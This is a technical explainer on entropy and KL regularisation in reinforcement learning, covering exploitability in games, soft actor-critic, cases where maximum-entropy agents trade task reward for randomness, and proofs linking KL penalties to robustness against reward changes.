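# Entropy and game-theoretic regularisation in reinforcement learning, and how they affect the brittleness of policies

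## What a policy, its entropy and its exploitability are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. It tends to produce policies, or rules for acting, that put nearly all their probability on one action in each situation, because giving probability to a worse action lowers the expected reward. Some of these policies are brittle, meaning that they do well in training but fail after a small change in conditions or against a new opponent. Partly to prevent this, developers add a regulariser, a term in the training objective that favours some policies for reasons other than reward. One kind favours policies that stay random, another penalises moving away from an older policy, and a third models an opponent. Whether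 any of them protects the policy, and against what, depends on a few quantities that need exact definitions.

### Policies and returns

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state (such as the position of the pieces on a board), the agent takes an action (a move), and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. Most work shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gets a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner.

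A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability in each state on one action, and stochastic otherwise. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the simplest set-up, the model receives a single reward when the answer is complete.

In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters. The policy gradient is the direction of change in those parameters that increases the expected return fastest. Training programs estimate it from samples. They repeatedly run the policy, record its actions and the returns that followed, and raise the probability of actions that turned out better than average. If the updates depend on reward alone, they keep raising the probability of whichever action looks best,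 and no lasting term in the objective keeps the other actions likely.

### Entropy and distance from a reference

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy in a given state it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take two actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.5). The entropy is log 2, or about 0.693 nats, which is the most that two actions allow. For (0.99, 0.01) the two terms are about 0.010 and 0.046, which makes 0.056 nats, a twelfth as much. A deterministic policy has entropy zero, and with n actions the maximum is log n, which only the uniform policy reaches.

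Low entropy does not show that a policy is good. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on language-model training, notes that a low-entropy model's continuations are predictable under its own distribution but can still be wrong. The paper also distinguishes the entropy of the next token from the entropy of the whole response, so two reported entropies may be measurements of different things.

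The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. For a policy π and a reference policy ρ it is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/ρ(a)].

The KL divergence of one distribution from another is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. The divergence of (0.99, 0.01) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.637, while the divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.99, 0.01) is 1.614, because the second case puts probability 0.5 on an action to which the reference gives only 0.01. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward.

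An entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of H(π) to the reward, is a special case of the KL penalty. Let ρ be uniform over n actions, so that ρ(a) = 1/n. Then log [π(a)/ρ(a)] equals log π(a) + log n, and averaging over π gives

KL(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π).

The numbers above agree: 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. Since log n is the same for every policy, a penalty on KL divergence from the uniform policy ranks policies in the same order as an entropy bonus. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses the KL form throughout because it is more general.

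The equivalence holds only for a uniform reference. With any other reference, a KL penalty keeps the policy random only where the reference is random. In language-model training, the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and Murphy explains that the penalty is used because the policy can otherwise overfit to the reward function. If the reference already puts 0.99 on one token, the policy minimises the penalty by copying it, which gives an entropy of 0.056 nats.

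### The softmax policy and its temperature

Suppose there is a single decision, each action a has an expected reward r(a), and the objective is expected reward plus α times entropy. The weight α is the temperature. The policy that maximises this objective is the softmax, or Boltzmann, policy:

π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ exp(r(b)/α),

with the sum in the denominator running over all actions b. Schulman and colleagues prove the version with a general reference, in which each exponential carries a factor ρ(a), and the proof is short. They write out the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy and the softmax policy, rearrange, and find that the regularised objective equals a constant minus α times that divergence. The divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two policies coincide.

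With two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, the better one gets probability 0.55 at α = 5, 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 0.2. The policy becomes deterministic as α approaches zero. It depends on the ratio of reward to temperature, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. In problems with many steps, the formula has the same form, but the expected future return of each action, including regularisation terms, replaces r(a).

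The entropy term changes which policy is best. In the example with α = 1, always choosing the better action scores 1, all of it from reward, while the softmax policy scores 1.31, with 0.73 from reward and 0.58 from entropy. *Will it Blend?* (2018) observes more generally that an entropy-regularised problem may have no deterministic optimum. In this example, randomness lowers expected reward by 0.27 per decision, and only the entropy term favours it. Some games require randomness even without an entropy term.

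### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Player 1 tries to maximise its expected return J(π₁, π₂), and player 2 tries to minimise it. A best response is a policy that does best against a fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

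In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also has the best worst-case expected return. The expected return that player 1 can guarantee is the value of the game. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) states that an optimal policy receives at least this value on average, whatever the opponent does. The value need not be zero. For Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a variant in which players cannot see each other's marks, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports a value of about 0.67 in favour of whoever moves first.

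Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. For a joint policy π = (π₁, π₂), Rudolph and colleagues define it as

expl(π) = [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2,

where the maximum runs over all policies π₁′ for player 1 and the minimum over all policies π₂′ for player 2. In words: train the worst possible opponent for each seat, and average what the two opponents win. The advantage of moving first cancels out. Exploitability zero means that π is a Nash equilibrium and that no opponent who plays each seat half the time can do better than tie. Conventions differ, though. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds the two terms without halving, which doubles every figure. The guarantee also belongs to two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players one can still write down a similar quantity, but *Student of Games* (2021) warns that equilibrium play means less there.

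In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who knows this and chooses paper. If both players use this policy, the formula gives an exploitability of (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the highest possible in this game. Every other deterministic policy has the same exploitability. The uniform policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has exploitability zero, since every reply to it wins, loses and ties equally often. A policy between these extremes, which chooses rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, loses an average of 0.1 per round to an opponent who always chooses paper.

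A policy that is impossible to exploit can still fail to take advantage of a weak opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round.

A policy is made hard to exploit by mixing actions in the right proportions, not simply by having high entropy. The uniform mixture is right in this example only because the payoffs are symmetrical. If rock against scissors paid 2 instead of 1, the equilibrium would move to one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. The uniform policy would still have the highest entropy, but it would lose a third of a point per round on average to an opponent who always plays rock.

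Developers often look for such a mixture through self-play, which means training a policy against copies of itself. Plain self-play can cycle endlessly, with paper replacing rock, scissors replacing paper, and rock replacing scissors.

### Where randomness is necessary

In a Markov decision process, a single agent sees the whole state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. Such a problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. The value of mixing several actions is a weighted average of their separate values, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action.

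*Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) extended the framework to two players with opposed goals. The argument for a deterministic optimum fails there, because the opponent's best reply depends on how the player mixes its actions. Games with alternating turns and nothing hidden, such as tic-tac-toe, still have a deterministic optimum, but many games with simultaneous moves or hidden information do not. Rudolph and colleagues call games with either feature imperfect-information games, and most of the results on exploitability concern them.

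Littman tested the difference on a toy version of soccer, played on a four-by-five grid, in which both players move at once. He trained two policies with Q-learning, a standard method that looks for deterministic policies, and two with his own variant, which looks for the mixture of moves with the best worst-case result. All four beat a random player in more than 99% of completed games. One of the Q-learning policies even won 76% against a hand-written opponent, well ahead of both mixed policies. Then he froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers. The mixed policies won 35% and 37.5%, short of the 50% that an exact solution would secure, which Littman took as a sign that training had not converged. In larger games too, a high win rate against a fixed set of opponents is almost no evidence of how a policy would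 do against an opponent that learns to exploit it.

### Three ways to be brittle

Losing to such an opponent is one kind of failure, and other kinds need different tests. One of these is failure in a changed environment. A commuter who has learned only the fastest route to work is late on the day the road closes. Unlike an opponent's move, the closure isn't chosen to make the commuter late, and the best response may still be a deterministic route, though a different one. Murphy describes the machine-learning counterpart, in which an agent overfits to one environment when its task was to cope with a family of them, such as the randomly generated levels of a video game. Altering the environment and measuring the return again tests for this kind of failure.

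A footballer who always aims penalties at the left corner scores until goalkeepers notice. The habit is vulnerable to an adaptive opponent, one who chooses or learns its behaviour in response to the policy it faces. Measuring the policy's exploitability, or at least training an opponent to beat it, would reveal this weakness, whereas testing it on different pitches and in different weather would not.

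A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is over-triggering: it takes a disruptive action more often than the benefit warrants. This can happen even if the kitchen hasn't changed and nobody is trying to outwit the alarm. If a timely warning prevents 100 units of damage and each sounding causes 1 unit of disturbance, the alarm should sound when the chance of a fire exceeds 1%. An alarm that sounds at 0.1% is badly set, however well it detects fires. Extra entropy can make this failure worse. Suppose a softmax policy with α = 0.2 chooses once an evening whether to sound the alarm, and on a quiet evening sounding it is worse than silence by 1 unit. The policy still sounds it with probability 0.007, or on about seven in a thousand quiet evenings.

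## How an entropy bonus changes what a policy learns

A policy usually starts training close to random and ends close to deterministic. Much of this change happens because the agent learns which actions are good. But the policy gradient can also lower entropy before the agent has properly tried the alternatives. An entropy bonus is a common remedy, and its effect on the finished policy depends on where in the calculation the developer adds it.

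### Why the policy gradient lowers entropy

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, with rewards 1 and 2, and picks the better one with probability p. The neural network gives each action a score, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the better action's score minus the other's. The expected reward is 1 + p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p).

Starting from p = 0.5, updates along this gradient with a step size of one raise p to 0.9 after 13 updates and to 0.99 after a little more than 100. The derivative is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so every update raises p, and the entropy falls towards zero. This does no harm here because the policy converges on the better action.

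In practice, training programs have to estimate this derivative from sampled actions, which creates a feedback loop. An action that turned out well becomes more likely, so the agent samples it more often, and more of the later updates concern that action. Suppose bad luck early in training has pushed p down to 0.01. The true gradient would still increase p, but its size is only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5. An agent that acts 100 times has a 37% chance of never trying the better action, in which case it has no evidence that the action is better.

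Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, trained an agent to reach a goal on the far side of a wall. The agent earned reward for getting closer and 500 points for arriving, and lost 200 points for hitting the wall. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, without an entropy bonus. The policy was a bell curve over possible moves. It settled on moves that end just in front of the wall, and the curve narrowed as training went on, making a detour less and less likely. The policy stayed there even though PPO's estimates for some detours were better than average.

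### A bonus for the current state

The simplest remedy adds the policy's entropy in each visited state to the training objective. For one sampled step, the program follows the gradient of

A(s,a) log π(a|s) + α H(π(·|s)),

where A(s,a), the advantage, is an estimate of how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s. The program treats A as a fixed number when it takes the gradient.

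In the two-action example, the derivative becomes p(1 − p)(1 − αθ). At p = 0.01, θ is about −4.6, so with α = 1 the push towards the better action is 5.6 times as strong as without the bonus. The program can also compute the entropy term from the policy's own probabilities, so this term raises the probability of a rare action even before the agent has sampled it. The derivative reaches zero at θ = 1/α, which gives the softmax policy. With α = 1, the probability of the better action therefore never rises above 0.73 unless the developer lowers α during training.

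*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) credits Williams and Peng (1991) with the first study of entropy in policy optimisation. The entropy bonus became familiar through A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a 2016 method in which several copies of an agent gather experience in parallel, and through PPO in 2017. The usual argument for the bonus was that it encourages exploration.

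A current-state bonus does not change the estimated value of each action, so it does not favour an action that leads to a state where almost any move works over one that leads to a state where only one precise move works. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls this use of entropy an "entropy cost", to distinguish it from an "entropy reward", which the agent collects at every step like any other reward. Many papers call both entropy regularisation, but the results below suggest that they behave quite differently.

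### Entropy as part of the return

Maximum-entropy RL is reinforcement learning with an entropy reward. The agent maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

so an action now counts as better if it leads to states where the policy will be random later. Two quantities keep track of this. The soft value V(s) is the expected future reward from state s plus α times the expected future entropy, including the entropy in s itself. The soft Q-value Q(s,a) is the same sum once the agent has committed itself to action a. They satisfy

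Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = E[Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)],

where s′ is the next state and the second average runs over the policy's actions. The second line is the expected Q-value plus α times the entropy. Together the two lines make up the soft Bellman equation.

The best policy under this objective is again a softmax, with Q in place of the immediate reward, so that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). Substituting it into the second line gives

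V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α),

with the sum running over actions. Ordinary Q-learning has the largest Q-value in this place. The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the maximum. For two actions with Q-values 1 and 0 it comes to 1.31 at α = 1 and to 1.001 at α = 0.2. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (2017) derives the ordinary maximum as the limit at zero temperature, and *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) points out that the soft update also approaches the ordinary one as rewards grow.

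The soft maximum depends on the number of good actions as well as the value of the best one. If a state offers n actions that all have the Q-value q, its soft value is q + α log n. At α = 1, a state with ten actions with a Q-value of 0 has a soft value of 2.30, more than a state with a single action with a Q-value of 2. An agent that maximises soft value will therefore give up some reward to reach states where many actions do about equally well. This preference may protect the agent, since a mistake there loses little reward, and such protection has been proved for certain changes in reward and dynamics. The preference can also lead the agent away from its task.

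Soft Q-learning learns these Q-values directly. Schulman and colleagues proved that its updates are equivalent to those of a policy-gradient method with entropy regularisation. On Atari video games, the entropy-regularised versions of both methods did as well as the standard versions or slightly better.

### Soft actor-critic and the automatic temperature

When there are only a few possible actions, a computer can calculate the sum in the soft value exactly. But when an action can take any value in a range, such as a motor torque between −1 and 1, the sum becomes an integral, and it is hard to sample actions in proportion to exp(Q/α). *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) extended soft Q-learning to such problems by training a second network to produce approximate samples. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) then proposed a more stable method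 that trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a Q-value network (the critic).

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, stores every step the agent takes in a buffer and repeatedly draws random batches from it. For each stored step it moves the critic's estimate of Q(s,a) towards

r + γ [Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)],

where a′ is a fresh action from the current policy. It then adjusts the actor to reduce the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution proportional to exp(Q/α). SAC keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a policy that seeks out high Q-values also seeks out overestimates. The actor is usually a bell curve squeezed into the permitted range of actions. It has one peak, so it cannot match a target distribution that has two.

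The same group's follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), proves that exact versions of these two steps, in alternation, converge to the best policy of the permitted form when the number of actions is finite. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks. The follow-up also removes the need to choose α by hand. The scale of the rewards differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves, and a good temperature changes with it. So the developer chooses a target entropy H̄ instead, and the problem becomes one of maximising reward while keeping the average entropy at or above H̄. The temperature acts as the price of that constraint. The program adjusts it by minimising

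J(α) = E[−α log π(a|s) − α H̄].

The derivative of this expression with respect to α is the policy's current entropy minus the target. α falls when the entropy is above the target and rises when it is below. The constraint applies to the average entropy over states, so the policy can be less random in some states and more random in others.

By default, the target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motors. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because the formula uses probability density, which can exceed 1, whereas the entropy of discrete actions never falls below zero. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is 0.69 for the full range from −1 to 1, zero at w = 1, and falls without limit as the interval narrows. A target of −1 per dimension is the entropy of a uniform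 distribution over about 18% of the range.

In simulated control tasks, with five training runs per method, SAC roughly matched its competitors on easy problems and beat them by a wide margin on hard ones. Haarnoja and colleagues also trained a small four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in about two hours. Without further training, the robot then managed a slope, a barrier of wooden blocks and a flight of steps. They attribute this to entropy maximisation, but they don't report training a robot without the entropy term, so the test can't separate the effect of entropy from the effect of the rest of the algorithm.

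When Haarnoja and colleagues call earlier methods brittle, they mostly mean that training fails unless the settings are just right. A method that trains reliably across settings can still produce policies that break in new conditions. In their simulated tests, they also switched off the policy's randomness and used the mean of its bell curve as the action. A policy used this way is deterministic, whatever its entropy was during training, so an adaptive opponent can predict what it will do.

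### How randomness makes optimisation easier

Ahmed and colleagues doubted that exploration fully explained why entropy bonuses work. They built a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another, small enough to calculate the exact gradient. Because the gradient wasn't estimated from samples, the agent couldn't miss a reward by failing to visit it. About a quarter of random starting points still led to the poorer reward. None did when they added an entropy term and gradually reduced it during training.

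Their explanation concerns the shape of the objective, pictured as a landscape over the network's parameters where height is return. The landscape was nearly flat around the poorer solution, and a valley separated that solution from the better one. The entropy term tilted the flat area so that many directions led upwards. Making the policy itself more random also filled in part of the valley.

Ahmed and colleagues then trained policies for three simulated robots, using a fixed amount of randomness instead of an entropy bonus. They set the width σ of the bell curve from which the robot drew its actions, trained at several widths, and scored each policy with the noise off. On Hopper and Walker, a one-legged and a two-legged robot, policies trained with wide curves ended with two to eight times the average reward of policies trained at σ = 0.1. Training at σ = 1 also tolerated update steps ten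 times as large. This may be because a hopping robot's return drops abruptly when an action passes the point at which it falls over, and averaging over many nearby actions makes the drop more gradual. On HalfCheetah, all widths led to similar final rewards and the landscape barely changed. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the benefit depends heavily on the environment, but warned that they had too few runs for fine comparisons.

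The wall task fits this account, because SAC got around the wall while PPO without a bonus got stuck. This is weak confirmation, since the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Ahmed and colleagues expected their analysis to cover both current-state bonuses and maximum-entropy RL. Later experiments tested the two separately, and most of the problems came from the entropy reward.

### When the agent prefers entropy to the task

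Yu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 per step, and can end the episode only by reaching the right end. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and it moves right only if that number is at least 0.8. A uniform policy has entropy 0.69, so at α = 0.2 each step earns an entropy reward of about 0.14. After the step penalty, the agent gains about 0.09 for each step it continues the episode, and it would lose this reward by finishing. In their runs, SAC with a fixed α hardly ever reached the right end. With the automatic temperature it eventually always did, but only after α had fallen far enough.

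The same thing happened in a less artificial task, where a simulated two-legged robot earns up to 300 points for walking forward and loses 100 for falling. One SAC policy learned to do the splits and stay there until time ran out, which earned entropy rewards without risking a fall. This behaviour persisted for a long time even after α had become small. Yu and colleagues also tested SACLite, a variant that drops future entropy from the critic but keeps the entropy term in the actor's update. It learned to walk without first getting stuck in the splits.

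These failures might arise because episodes can end, and Yu and colleagues had some success reducing them by adjusting the average entropy reward to zero. Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem in which every route has the same length, so differences in episode length play no part. Actions are again numbers between −1 and 1. At the start, negative actions lead to a good state and positive ones to a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to choose a negative action first, then one between −0.1 and 0.1.

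With α = 1, the best policy under the maximum-entropy objective spreads evenly over the safe window in the good state, which has width 0.2, and almost never leaves it. The reward is 1 and the entropy is log 0.2, or −1.61, so the soft value is −0.61. In the bad state, the policy can spread over the whole range. The reward is −1 and the entropy is log 2, or 0.69, so the soft value is −0.31. After discounting by 0.99, the paper's values at the starting point are −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one. The bad state therefore has the higher value, even though the policy would almost always act safely in the good one.

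The good state yields 2 more units of reward, but the other state yields log 10 = 2.30 more nats of entropy. The agent therefore prefers the good state only if 2 > 2.30α, or α is below about 0.87. Discounting doesn't affect this threshold, because it shrinks both soft values by the same factor. At α = 0.2, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their larger experiments, the softmax policy picks the good state more than 99.9% of the time.

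At α = 1 the bad state has the higher soft value, but only by 0.30, so the exact softmax policy goes there 57% of the time and to the good state 43%. SAC did worse when Zhang and colleagues trained it on this problem. Its policy could have only one peak, which ended up in the wrong half, and nearly every attempt ended in the bad state. PPO learned to go to the good state.

A current-state bonus would have avoided most of the damage here. The two halves of the range are equally wide, so entropy at the starting point favours neither, and the critic's values would be the plain rewards of 1 and −1. With α = 1, the softmax policy would then choose the good state about 88% of the time.

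### How bad it can get

Lowering α below 0.87 solves this problem, but a similar one exists at any temperature. At α = 0.2, the agent still prefers the bad state if its reward is between 0.54 and 1. The agent then gives up less reward, at most 0.46, which is α times the difference in entropy. That difference grows with the number of things the agent has to control at once. If the agent had to keep each of four motors within a tenth of its range, the difference would be 9.2 nats, and at α = 0.2 the agent could give up as much as 1.84 in reward.

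Zhang and colleagues generalise the example into a theorem. They take any decision problem with continuous actions, pick any state in it, and insert a new state between that state and each one that can follow it. In each inserted state, some actions lead to the original next state and the rest end the episode. Adjusting the proportion of actions in each group and the reward for ending the episode can give each inserted state any soft value. The maximum-entropy optimal policy can then take any form in the chosen state, including the worst possible one, while staying the same in the rest of the original problem. With a suitable reward on the actions that lead to the original next state, the policy that maximises reward alone doesn't change anywhere. If every state is modified this way, the maximum-entropy optimal policy gets only as much reward as the worst policy did in the original problem.

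Even a perfect algorithm would converge to this policy, so more data or better exploration wouldn't fix the failure. But the theorem only shows that such problems exist. The trap is designed for a temperature chosen in advance. For any given problem, a low enough temperature restores the ordinary optimum. Whether real tasks contain such traps at the temperatures people use is an empirical question.

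### Vehicles, quadrotors and a quadruped

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO on three tasks that call for precise control: steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor (a small helicopter) along a straight path by setting the speeds of its four rotors, and making a simulated four-legged robot walk. SAC did worse than PPO on all three, over five training runs each. It did better than PPO on Hopper, on the wall task and on Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing upright and balance. When the researchers simplified the quadrotor so that the agent no longer had to steady it sideways, SAC learned to fly it too.

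This comparison alone wouldn't show that entropy caused the difference, because SAC and PPO also differ in how they reuse data, how they estimate values and how far they move at each update. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second critic on the same stored experience as SAC's own, but without the entropy terms. When the vehicle was about to leave the track, SAC's critic gave its highest value to an action that took it further off. The second critic gave its highest values to braking and steering back, which PPO had learned to do. The critics differed in a similar way on the quadrotor, where SAC applied too little thrust to stay up. The stored experience therefore contained the information SAC needed, but the entropy terms obscured it.

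They then developed a variant, SAC-AdaEnt, that samples several actions in each state and measures how similar the plain and soft critics' ratings are. If the ratings differ too much, it updates the policy with the plain critic. Otherwise, it uses the soft one. They made the same change to soft Q-learning. The table gives the average score and its standard deviation. Higher scores are better in every column.

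| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The quadrotor result is the most convincing, because AdaEnt cut SAC's losses roughly in half and made the runs far more consistent. On the vehicle, the average improved by more than a third, but the spread between runs is about as large as the improvement. The automatic temperature helped on the vehicle and hurt on the quadrotor, which is unsurprising because it applies the same α in every state, while the problem occurs only in certain states. On Hopper, AdaEnt kept most of SAC's average but had about three times the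 spread. Zhang and colleagues report the quadruped and PPO scores only as learning curves, so the size of those gaps is harder to judge.

They accept that maximum-entropy RL can improve both exploration and robustness, and they don't claim that it is unsuitable for control. On Hopper, they found SAC leaning forward into a risky position that the plain critic rated poorly at the time but that proved useful later in training. They think entropy misdirects the agent in both cases, and that whether this helps depends on the environment. They also don't offer AdaEnt as a practical algorithm. It has to compare two sets of values across the whole range of actions in each state, which they consider unrealistic in high dimensions, and they warn that it may remove some of the benefits of entropy along with the harm.

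All of these agents were scored in the conditions they trained in, with no opponent trying to beat them. The scores show that an entropy reward can reduce performance on tasks that need precision, but they don't measure whether the surviving policies would cope better with a heavier vehicle or a gust of wind.

### Whether the critic should count entropy at all

AdaEnt keeps the entropy term in the actor's update when it switches critics, so in the states where it switches, it does what SACLite does in every state. Yu and colleagues compared SACLite with ordinary SAC on a large set of continuous-control tasks and report that SACLite performed as well or better and was comparably robust. They had found only two earlier comparisons of this kind, both small, and neither showed a clear advantage for the entropy reward.

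Experiments with discrete actions support the same conclusion. SAC does poorly on Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves, and several groups had tried to fix this by adding terms and settings. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) removed entropy from the critic and kept everything else, including the automatic temperature. Over 20 games with five runs each, the modified version performed substantially better than the original and also beat the earlier fixes. They also designed a family of related methods, some of which performed well with no entropy term at all. These results make it doubtful that Atari agents need the bonus to keep exploring, at least if some other part of the method restrains the updates.

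Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy SoftMax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, propose a different remedy. They suspect that the entropy reward's main problem is that it is hard to manage in practice, so they keep it but estimate future reward and future entropy separately. This improved PPO and a related method, both on the training tasks and in generalisation to other tasks. Part of SAC's trouble may therefore come from using one network to estimate the sum of two very different quantities. However, better estimates would not help in the problem with the good and bad states, because the soft values there are already exact and the bad state still has the higher value at α = 1.

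## Why entropy can protect against changed rewards and dynamics

Zhang and colleagues showed that an entropy reward can harm performance on tasks that need precision. Developers may accept this in the hope that the policy will cope better when conditions change. This hope is partly supported by a proof that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward when an imagined adversary can alter the rewards within a set limit. The guarantee covers only the alterations within that limit, which make up the robust set. For changes in dynamics, the rules that determine which state comes next, the proof is weaker and concerns a different reward from the one the agent trains on.

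### An imagined adversary

Take a single decision with rewards r(a), a policy π, a reference policy ρ and a temperature α. The adversary subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action, and a negative Δ(a) raises the reward. Its budget is

Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1.

Leaving the rewards unchanged fits the budget, because exp(0) = 1 and the reference probabilities add up to 1. If the adversary cuts one reward, that action's term grows, so the adversary has to raise another reward to stay within the budget. The term grows exponentially with the size of the cut, so large cuts use up the budget quickly. With a uniform reference over n actions, the adversary can never cut a reward by more than α log n.

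The adversary's changes cost the policy Σ π(a)Δ(a) on average. To find the largest possible loss, subtract α KL(π‖ρ) and collect everything inside one logarithm:

Σ π(a)Δ(a) − α KL(π‖ρ) = α Σ π(a) log [ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) / π(a)].

The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Here the average of the ratio in square brackets is Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/α), which the budget keeps at or below 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the right-hand side cannot be positive, and the loss cannot exceed α KL(π‖ρ). The adversary inflicts exactly this loss by choosing

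Δ(a) = α log [π(a)/ρ(a)],

which makes every ratio equal to 1 and uses up the budget. The KL penalty is therefore the most that the adversary can take from the policy:

Σ π(a)r(a) − α KL(π‖ρ) = min Σ π(a)[r(a) − Δ(a)],

where the minimum runs over all changes within the budget. Since the two sides agree for every policy, the policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

### Two actions with rewards 2 and 1

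Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1, α = 1, and the reference is uniform. The softmax policy is (0.731, 0.269). The adversary's best choice is to cut the first reward by log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and raise the second by 0.62. Both rewards are then 1.62, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. The softmax policy and the adversary's changes therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

| Policy | Expected reward, no changes | Worst case within the budget |
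|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Softmax (0.731, 0.269) | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Uniform (0.5, 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The softmax policy gives up 0.27 when the rewards are as expected and gains 0.31 in the worst case. The uniform policy loses nothing to the adversary, but only because it already earns so little. If the policy always takes the first action, the adversary can raise the second reward by any amount, since the agent never collects it, and use nearly the whole budget to lower the first.

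This protection applies only to a policy that samples its actions. If a developer trains with entropy but then makes the agent always take its most likely action, the first row of the table applies instead. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) pointed out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that many papers on maximum-entropy RL evaluate their agents this way.

The budget also shrinks as the temperature α falls. At α = 0.2, the adversary can cut either reward by at most 0.14, so the guarantee covers only small errors. If the reference policy gives one action probability 0.99, the adversary can cut that action's reward by at most about 0.01α. A KL penalty towards a nearly deterministic reference therefore guarantees almost no protection against a fall in the reward for the action the reference favours.

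### From one decision to many

Eysenbach and Levine proved that maximum-entropy RL over whole episodes is equivalent to a game against an adversary who chooses the reward function. Ortega and Lee had described the single-decision version in 2014. Eysenbach and Levine also connected maximum-entropy RL to another kind of uncertainty, where the goal is fixed but hidden from the agent. In their example, someone has hidden a cookie in one of two jars, and an agent that always looks in the same jar may never find it.

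They show that the policy with the fewest expected attempts chooses each option in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is correct. If the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8, the agent should look left two thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average. This result assumes the agent doesn't remember earlier attempts. An agent that did would look left first and then, if needed, right, which takes 1.2 attempts on average and no randomness.

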